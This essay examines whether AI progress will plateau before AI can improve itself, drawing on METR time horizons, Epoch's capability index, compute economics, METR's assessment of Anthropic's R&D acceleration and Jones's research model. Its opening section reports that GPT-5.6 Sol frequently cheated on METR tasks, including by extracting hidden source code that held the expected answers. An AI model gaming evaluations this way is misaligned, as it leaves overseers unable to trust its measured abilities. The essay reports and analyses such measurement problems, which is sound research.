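The figures from 2026 are much less certain than the earlier ones. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that the best models fail.

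METR (2026) gives three values for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got 11.3 hours by counting the attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours by leaving them out, and more than 270 hours by counting them as successes. It considers none of these values robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and added that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

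The horizon data are good evidence of rapid growth up to early 2026, but we can hardly tell from them whether growth has sped up or slowed down since. METR has seen no evidence of growth slowing, so it has not fitted an S-curve to the data.

### What happened after the plateau forecasts

The closest thing to a real plateau came early. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's lead, scored only 0.3 points higher. In early 2024 there was therefore respectable evidence that progress had plateaued, but that conclusion soon proved wrong.

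The better-known announcement came that November, when several news organisations reported that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains than AI companies had hoped. Many people summarised this as "scaling has hit a wall". OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning, came out in February 2025 and disappointed many users. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, about two points above the trend for models of its kind, so the older method was still improving at its usual rate. But o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. The forecasters were right that larger training runs on text were no longer the quickest way to a better model, but wrong that progress would slow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds it ironic that the faster trend began just as people were talking about a wall.

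The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the idea that progress had stalled. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and some commentators took their disappointment as proof. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 on the index, but only 2.5 more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months before. Regular users had already seen most of the improvement in the models in between. GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend line, and the top score then rose another 12.5 points in ten months, with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the first six of those months, the longest time horizon METR had measured more than tripled.

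Recent forecasts of AI progress have often been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra published predictions for the year. A few weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative". Another group used data up to April 2026 to forecast models' time horizons on problems they must solve without writing out any working. They expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, the same group estimated in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* that OpenAI's new model probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

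These failures discredit particular forecasts, but they don't show that the next forecast will fail. When Epoch AI ran its analysis in September 2026, no model in its data had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5, while the trend line had reached 164.5 by mid-August. That gap is well within the normal scatter, and the data don't include GPT-6 Astra, but the first months of a real plateau would look much the same.

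### Whether the gains are confined to tasks that are easy to check

The measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. WeirdML, the only measure in Epoch AI's report that did not speed up, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained models for such conditions, but warns that it has only a year of earlier data for comparison.

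Work that passes an automatic test can also fall well short of doing the job. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. METR has likewise found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole.

This is a strong objection to reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a professional's ordinary work, but a weaker argument for a plateau. Scores on WeirdML kept rising at a constant rate, and METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. If AI improves more slowly at tasks that are hard to check, it will still reach any given standard, but later.

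The objection is stronger for AI research itself. If AI stays much worse at choosing experiments than at running them, progress could level off before AI can do the research alone, as the cycle claim predicts.

### Chips, electricity and money

Developers have bought much of this growth with more computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, cites an estimate that the computing power behind AI models has grown three- to fourfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency also improved 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, which is about 2.5-fold a year. If computing power grows 3.5-fold, the two together multiply a developer's effective computing power by about nine each year.

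If the supply of computing power stopped growing tomorrow, efficiency gains alone would still give a factor of 2.5 a year, so a doubling that now takes about four months would take nine. Progress would continue at less than half its current pace. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to find more efficient methods.

The cost of continuing to scale up training depends heavily on the price of computing power. Todd reports that computing power has historically become about 30 per cent cheaper each year. If that continues, a developer that increases its computing power 3.5-fold each year has to spend about 2.5 times as much as the year before, and the successor to a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $88 billion in five years. At constant prices, it would cost $525 billion. But prices rose by 30 per cent in the four months before Todd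 wrote in spring 2026.

So far, customers have helped to pay the rising costs. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. That is faster than costs would rise even if prices stayed constant. But he doubts that Anthropic, the fastest-growing of these companies, can keep growing this fast, because there isn't enough computing power to serve that many customers. New chip factories and power connections take years to build, so spending more can't quickly relieve a shortage of chips or power.

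Reinforcement learning gave developers a temporary way round these limits. If it uses 1 per cent of the computing power in a training run, a developer can increase that amount a hundredfold while only doubling the total. Reinforcement learning then makes up half of the run, and from that point it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that time horizons will return to the older, slower trend in 2026 or 2027.

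A slowdown of that kind might come too late to support the cycle claim. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in February 2026, and reaching 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, would take 6.4 more doublings. Models would get there in spring 2028 if the figure doubled every four months, or in late 2029 at the old pace of seven months. The same essay predicts that further growth in computing power will cost trillions of dollars after 2030, so even at the slower pace, models would reach 1,000 hours before funding ran short.

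This calculation extends a trend far beyond the tasks measured so far, and AI research involves more than six-month software tasks. In February 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa used a simple model to forecast that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. If he is right, spending could reach its limit before AI research is fully automated. The kind of credit crisis that worries the Bank of England could also happen well before 2030.

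Some evidence suggests that progress has become less dependent on extra chips. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its findings: faster growth in training compute does not explain the company's recent speed-up, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

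### Anthropic's three futures

In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark take the possibility of a plateau seriously enough to make it the first of three futures.

In that future, the exponential curves flatten into S-curves, perhaps because more data and computing power can't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Developers would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. Chip production, the electricity grid or the connections between chips might also limit progress, or a sudden shock might cut off supplies. Even so, the authors would expect existing models to bring major changes. In its first weeks of use by Anthropic's partners, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software.

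The second future, which Anthropic considers the likeliest on present evidence, is the one in which AI does most of the development work and people set directions and judge results. Its limits come from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people do, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

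If AI works ten times as fast as people but does only half of the work, the whole job gets done 1.8 times as fast. If AI does 80 per cent of the work, the job gets done 3.6 times as fast, and at 95 per cent, 6.9 times. The remaining human work becomes the bottleneck, and Anthropic says this has already happened with human code review.

The third future is full automation. The pace of progress would then depend on the supply of computing power and how quickly AI finds more efficient methods, while people would mostly oversee and check the work.

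Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely because every ability they can measure, including less tangible ones such as code quality, has followed the same rising curve, and none has started to level off. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an S-curve doesn't visibly level off early on either. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the models' future. In reply to the worry about judgement, Favaro and Clark point out that models once couldn't explain why a joke is funny, then learned to. Research judgement may be another such ability. Even if it isn't, people who no longer have to write code or run experiments can still direct far more research than before.

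### No clean "before"

The word "until" in the cycle claim implies a point at which AI becomes able to improve itself, and the history of AI development makes that point hard to identify. Anthropic's staff worked without AI assistance when they began building Claude in 2021. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots. By 2025 agents were editing whole files, and by 2026 people were handing agents hours of work at a time. Each step gave AI a larger part in making its successor, but none of them marks the point when it became able to improve itself.

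Amdahl's law suggests that the effects should also come gradually, with research speeding up as AI's share of the work rises from half to 80 per cent and then to 95. The feedback strengthens throughout, so no special event is needed at the end of an ordinary phase. If each tool helps people find the next technique a little sooner, the long gaps between S-curves that would produce a plateau become less likely.

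A defender of the cycle claim can fairly answer that we can still say what happens before a gradual change. Day turns into night without a sharp boundary, yet we can say what happens before dark. The defender only needs to choose a degree of self-improvement as the threshold and use it consistently.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting it requires two things. Overall progress must be going, or be about to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's own work rather than more computing power. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, thinks the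 company has already crossed it.

If Cotra is right, the cycle claim has failed at Anthropic by that standard, because progress did not plateau first. By the stricter standard of full automation, progress could still plateau first, but the plateau would have to begin while AI was already speeding up the research.

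## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Cotra's judgement that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold rests on an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

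METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", those with a clear goal and a clear test of success. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this restriction, which matters because much of research is deciding what the task should be.

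### What a straight line on a capability index means

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. An index of this type gives each model an ability, *A*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. A computer then finds the values that best reproduce the real scores, using a formula such as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*))),

where *s* sets how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Two models can therefore have comparable scores even if they took different tests.

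The index's zero and the size of its points are arbitrary, but on any one benchmark each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Going from 50 to 67 per cent correct roughly doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, and so does going from 98 to 99 per cent, from 49:1 to 99:1. A rising straight line on the index therefore means that the odds on a given test are multiplying at a constant rate. A plateau would appear as a flat line, and acceleration as a line that gets steeper.

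The same progress looks different on other scales. Claude Opus 4.6 scored five points more than Claude Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index, an unremarkable step. Its time horizon was more than twice as long, a larger gain in hours than all earlier models had made combined. It is safer to compare a model's progress with earlier progress on the same scale than to call either fast.

An estimate of a model's ability is also less reliable when the model scores 98 or 99 per cent, because a handful of faulty questions can then shift the estimate a long way. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models are close to full marks.

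### How firm the doubling is

Anthropic's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, so the company now makes roughly as much progress in a year as it used to make in two. METR also tried other methods and sets of models.

| METR's analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main method | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
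| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | about 2 |

The confidence interval in the first row depends on the main method being right. The second row gives more reason for caution, because a speed-up of 1.1 would be too small to matter much.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other companies' scores make the earlier trend look better than it was. Public data somewhat support the lower figure, since a single straight line fits Epoch AI's record-setting models from September 2024 onwards, with no bend in October 2025.

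Those data cover only models that outsiders can test, but METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the added scores are decisive because they make it much harder to believe that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. One could argue for that explanation from the public models alone.

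A one-time jump may still explain part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted METR's chart and found that the data points fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump happens once, while faster growth keeps adding to the total. The same user inferred from matching dates that two of the internal data points are probably earlier versions of models that Anthropic later released. They differ from the public versions by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. If they are earlier versions, the chart contains fewer independent observations than it appears to.

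Progress has also sped up by about this much before, when Epoch AI's index accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. METR's baseline starts one month earlier, so Anthropic's recent speed-up comes on top of that one. But the earlier acceleration also makes a doubled pace weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because a better training method, found mostly by people, had produced nearly the same effect.

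### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thinks that factors other than AI influenced the first part of the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times its old level and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same figure.

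It surprised them because in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4 per cent. Other forecasters had also expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic itself had put the figure at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's assessment.

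The reasons for the 80 per cent are mostly secret because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Someone who could read everything would therefore have better grounds for an opinion but might still disagree with METR.

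Some facts about the process bear on how far outsiders should trust METR. Partway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety research. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions. Lorica notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR disclosed the awkward parts itself, and none of this suggests that it got the answer wrong.

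In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

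If METR's attribution is even roughly right, AI was speeding up the research in July, whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03. With a threshold of exactly 2, such a small difference in measurement determines whether the threshold was met.

Despite the speed-up, Claude cannot yet do the research by itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic is still at AI assistance, though that assistance appears to have become strong enough to speed up research.

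### Google DeepMind's steady line

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind came to what looks like the opposite conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but also finds that AI is automating some components of the work, while people remain involved.

Google combined the results of 123 models on 92 benchmarks into one index, and the best scores rose steadily by about 0.1 points a month. Anthropic's 29 points a year is in different units, so only the shapes of the two trend lines can be compared. Google's is straight, while Anthropic's bends upwards. According to Decrypt, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by then, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which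 Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

AI could have made a difference even if the trend is a straight line. Developers normally have to add more researchers and computing power each year just to keep progress steady, because they make the easier improvements first. If AI supplied part of that extra effort, progress might have slowed without it. Google's finding rules out a large acceleration, but AI may still have prevented a slowdown. If it did, that would weaken the claim that AI progress must plateau until AI can improve itself.

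On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI now helps the company's researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. Kavukcuoglu credited this with better models and a faster schedule. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November.

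The number of releases is poor evidence of acceleration. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are closer to a product range than to successive generations. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would never give up human oversight entirely, and he did not claim that the process runs without people.

His statement is partly compatible with the October report. AI can be a major factor in how a company makes its models, as electricity is, without speeding up the company's progress. But the two accounts differ about Argon. Google's report attributed it to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu attributed the run of releases that includes it largely to self-improvement. Things may have changed in six weeks, especially for the later models. But until Google publishes index scores that show an acceleration, the October finding is better supported than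 a remark in an interview.

The findings about Anthropic and Google can both be true. The two companies may use AI to different degrees and have different bottlenecks. The findings also rest on different benchmarks, and METR included unreleased models. The periods studied explain less of the difference, since both cover the year to October 2026. Different thresholds for a "significant" speed-up may explain more. If AI had made Google's progress 1.2 times as fast, Google could reasonably call that insignificant, while METR, which would not be surprised by a 1.3-times speed-up at Anthropic, might see it as the low end of the same effect.

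Google's and Anthropic's figures contradict each other only if either company is taken to represent the whole field. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts discussed two views of AI's growing part in research. One view was that it is a sign that full automation is on its way, and the other was that it is "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Google's October figures still fit the second view easily. Anthropic's fit it only if METR has overestimated the speed-up or AI's share of it, because ordinary software tools are not known to have nearly doubled a leading company's pace in a year.

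### What Anthropic measured inside the company

Anthropic has published a lot of data on how its staff use Claude, mostly in *When AI builds itself*. The measurements are of very different kinds, and some are much more informative about research than others.

The simplest measure is the share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote. Anthropic puts it in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, and at more than 80 per cent by May 2026. The company counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, which probably understates Claude's share because the tracing has gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. But a company could have AI write all its code without finishing anything sooner, so the share doesn't show whether research has sped up.

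The amount of code each engineer merges is a closer measure of speed. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

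Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. No manager would have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes were presumably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

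In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. They were asked to consider only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which avoids the problem with the 800 fixes. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds the general claim plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

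People are known to misjudge whether AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR had experienced developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, even though they believed it was making them faster. The result is a good reason not to rely on impressions, though it is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, because those tools were far weaker than Mythos. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

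Trials now tend to underestimate how much AI helps developers, whereas self-reports tend to overestimate it. In a later trial by METR (2026), 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. These are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial probably underestimated its effect.

The training-speed test measures the model's performance directly instead of relying on opinion. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

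| Who optimised the code | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3 times |
| A skilled human researcher, in four to eight hours | about 4 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 52 times |

These numbers depend on how wasteful the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training, where engineers have already removed most of the waste. The test does show that within a year Claude went from somewhat worse than a skilled person to much better, at a task where someone else had set the goal and the measure of success.

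Anthropic also tried to measure how well models choose what to do next, which is more central to research. It looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

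Anthropic picked those moments because the person had chosen badly, which made it easier for the model to do better. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Nobody knows in advance which kind of moment they are in. If a session contained equal numbers of both, and Mythos's suggestion was better in 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second, it would be better about 42 per cent of the time overall. A researcher who always deferred to Claude would then do worse than one who never did. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is as good as a researcher's.

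### Why faster work is not equally faster progress

These measurements are several steps removed from the pace at which models improve, which METR and Google tried to measure, and some of the gain is lost at each step.

The first loss is that writing more code does not produce proportionally more finished work. By Amdahl's law, an engineer who used to spend half her time writing code, and can now write it eight times as fast, gets through the same mix of work only 1.8 times as fast. To merge eight times as much code, she has to take on many tasks that were not worth the effort before, and most of these are worth less than the work she already did. They still have some value, or she would not do them. METR's Thomas Kwa has argued that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of individual Anthropic researchers.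 A doubling would be far less than an eightfold increase, but still large compared with the gains from most office software.

More of the speedup is then lost between researchers' work and the models they produce. Cotra works backward, asking how much faster researchers would have to be for a company's overall progress to double.

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Faster researchers speed up only the second. If the two have contributed equally to progress, and the growth of computing power doesn't change, then algorithmic progress has to *triple* for the total to double. (One unit from each makes two; one unit and three make four.)
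2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take computing power as well as people. In a simple model where people and computing power matter equally, the rate of discovery goes with the square root of research labour. To triple it, a company needs the equivalent of nine times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour required goes on rising for as long as the faster pace lasts.

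Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times from the first two steps. The third step leads to a rough guess of ten times today, close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report from their internal models. The next table works through the first two steps forwards, using the same equal shares.

| Research uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of progress |
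|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

An uplift of two, which most companies would consider a great success, raises the overall pace by only a fifth. On an index with noisy scores, the trend could still easily look like a straight line. So Google's report that AI writes most of its code is compatible with its report that progress has not noticeably accelerated. Anthropic's poll, taken at face value, would have implied a pace of about 1.5 in March 2026.

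Cotra stresses that an uplift of ten means researchers do *everything* ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to one another, as if they lived through ten days for every day outside. This is a stronger claim than giving each researcher nine assistants, since a team of ten rarely does ten times as much useful work as one person. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written after the spring poll, uses the same strict definition and describes even a factor of four as very unlikely. A factor of four would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having staff who put in four hours of work for every hour that passed, without tiring.

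If it is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers now work ten times as fast in this sense, perhaps Cotra's starting point is wrong, and either progress has not doubled or AI is not the main reason. METR's range allows for less than a doubling. Progress at 1.3 times the earlier pace would need an uplift of only about two and a half times, well within what many sceptics accept. The square root is also an assumption. A smaller uplift would produce the same acceleration if people matter more than computing power in finding better algorithms, but a company with more ideas than computers to test them on would need a larger one.

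### Counting discoveries

Much of this uncertainty comes from inferring results from the effort that went into them. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at results more directly in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a study that METR published in August 2026. They examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery.

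This method measures discoveries, so a larger codebase or a more confident researcher matters only if it leads to one. Outsiders can also check public records, which they can't do with METR's evidence from Anthropic. But an upward bend could mean that more people are looking or that they are reporting smaller finds, and a simple count gives a minor flaw in a program the same weight as a major one. An acceleration in security or mathematics also wouldn't by itself make the next model any better. It would show that AI can speed up some kinds of research, but not whether it can speed up AI research.

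Of the three fields, algorithms are the closest to AI research. Some of the evidence on algorithms comes from public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Another METR study, from April 2026, sorted the contributions to that contest into those made by people and those made by AI agents. Such a record can show how quickly a training recipe improves and who improved it, which are the two hardest things to establish inside a company. But the contest's model is very small, and a technique that works on it may not help a large one.

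Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that benchmarks, which supply most of the existing evidence, may not reflect how much research AI has automated. They propose that developers and others track the extent of automation and its effects directly, including whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety research and whether people can still oversee the work as it accelerates. Companies would have to supply much of that information. Discoveries that improve the training of frontier models would settle the matter most directly, but they are trade secrets. Anthropic, for example, removed estimates of algorithmic progress, among other things, from METR's assessment.

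## Whether the feedback would be strong enough to sustain acceleration

If METR is right, AI has already sped up research at Anthropic. But Anthropic was also adding staff and chips at the time, as leading developers do every year. Acceleration would be self-sustaining if progress kept speeding up even after a developer stopped adding staff and chips. A standard equation from economics shows that this might not happen even if AI did all the research.

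### Jones's equation for research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research turns into technical progress. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, and with constant elasticities it reads

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which researchers improve it.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of discovery with respect to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements. If it is 0.8, they make only 1.74 times as many, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.
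- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *L*^λ / *A*^β. If β is above zero, growth slows unless the company adds researchers. If β is 1, for example, and the team stays the same size, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent.

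Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, labour rises in proportion to efficiency. (This assumes that models get cheaper to run as fast as they get cheaper to train.) In suitable units *L* equals *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^λ × *A*^(1 − β) = *A*^(1 + λ − β).

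The growth rate is now *A*^(λ − β), so it rises as *A* grows only if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Outcome | β | Combined exponent, 1 + λ − β | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzling out | 1.2 | 0.6 | 12, 15.8, 20.9, 27.6, 36.4 | 47 years |
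| Steady exponential growth | 0.8 | 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| Acceleration | 0.4 | 1.4 | 12, 9.1, 6.9, 5.2, 4.0 | 3.9 years |

AI does all the research in every row, but only the bottom row leads to an explosion. Steady growth is the boundary between the other two outcomes, and it is unlikely because it requires λ and β to be exactly equal.

A feedback that fizzles out could still begin with a large jump. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI can automate AI research, software would at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Suppose efficiency had been tripling every year and full automation made progress eight times as fast. With the fizzling exponent from the table, progress would fall back to its old pace after about two years. By then efficiency would have risen about 180-fold,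 which would have taken nearly five years at the old pace.

### Why the loops must add up to more than one

Treating twice the efficiency as twice as many AI researchers is crude, because better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model efficiency as affecting discovery through AI capability, which gives two feedback loops.

In one loop, existing efficiency affects how easy the next improvement is to find. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. They calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent, the core loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

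Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the loops sum to more than one. The growth rate is d*A*/d*t* divided by *A*, so when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, the growth rate increases only if discovery rises by more than 1 per cent. With a core loop of 0.6, a direct loop of 0.3 gives a sum of 0.9 and the growth rate falls, while a direct loop of 0.5 gives 1.1 and it rises. In the simplified case above, the direct loop is 1 − β and the core loop is λ, so their sum is the combined exponent.

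This condition does not require full automation, and it can include feedback loops other than the core one. Revenue that buys more chips adds to the total feedback, so it might help if the core loop is too weak on its own.

### Fifteen per cent per point

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three numbers, which must exceed one:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency.

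One estimate of the return to research divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled every year, but so have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments, which puts the return at about 1.

They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient. With a return of 1, that requires about 15 per cent more research effort. The feedback can therefore sustain itself only if a model that is one point better raises research effort by at least 15 per cent, enough to produce the next point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have met the condition if switching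 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

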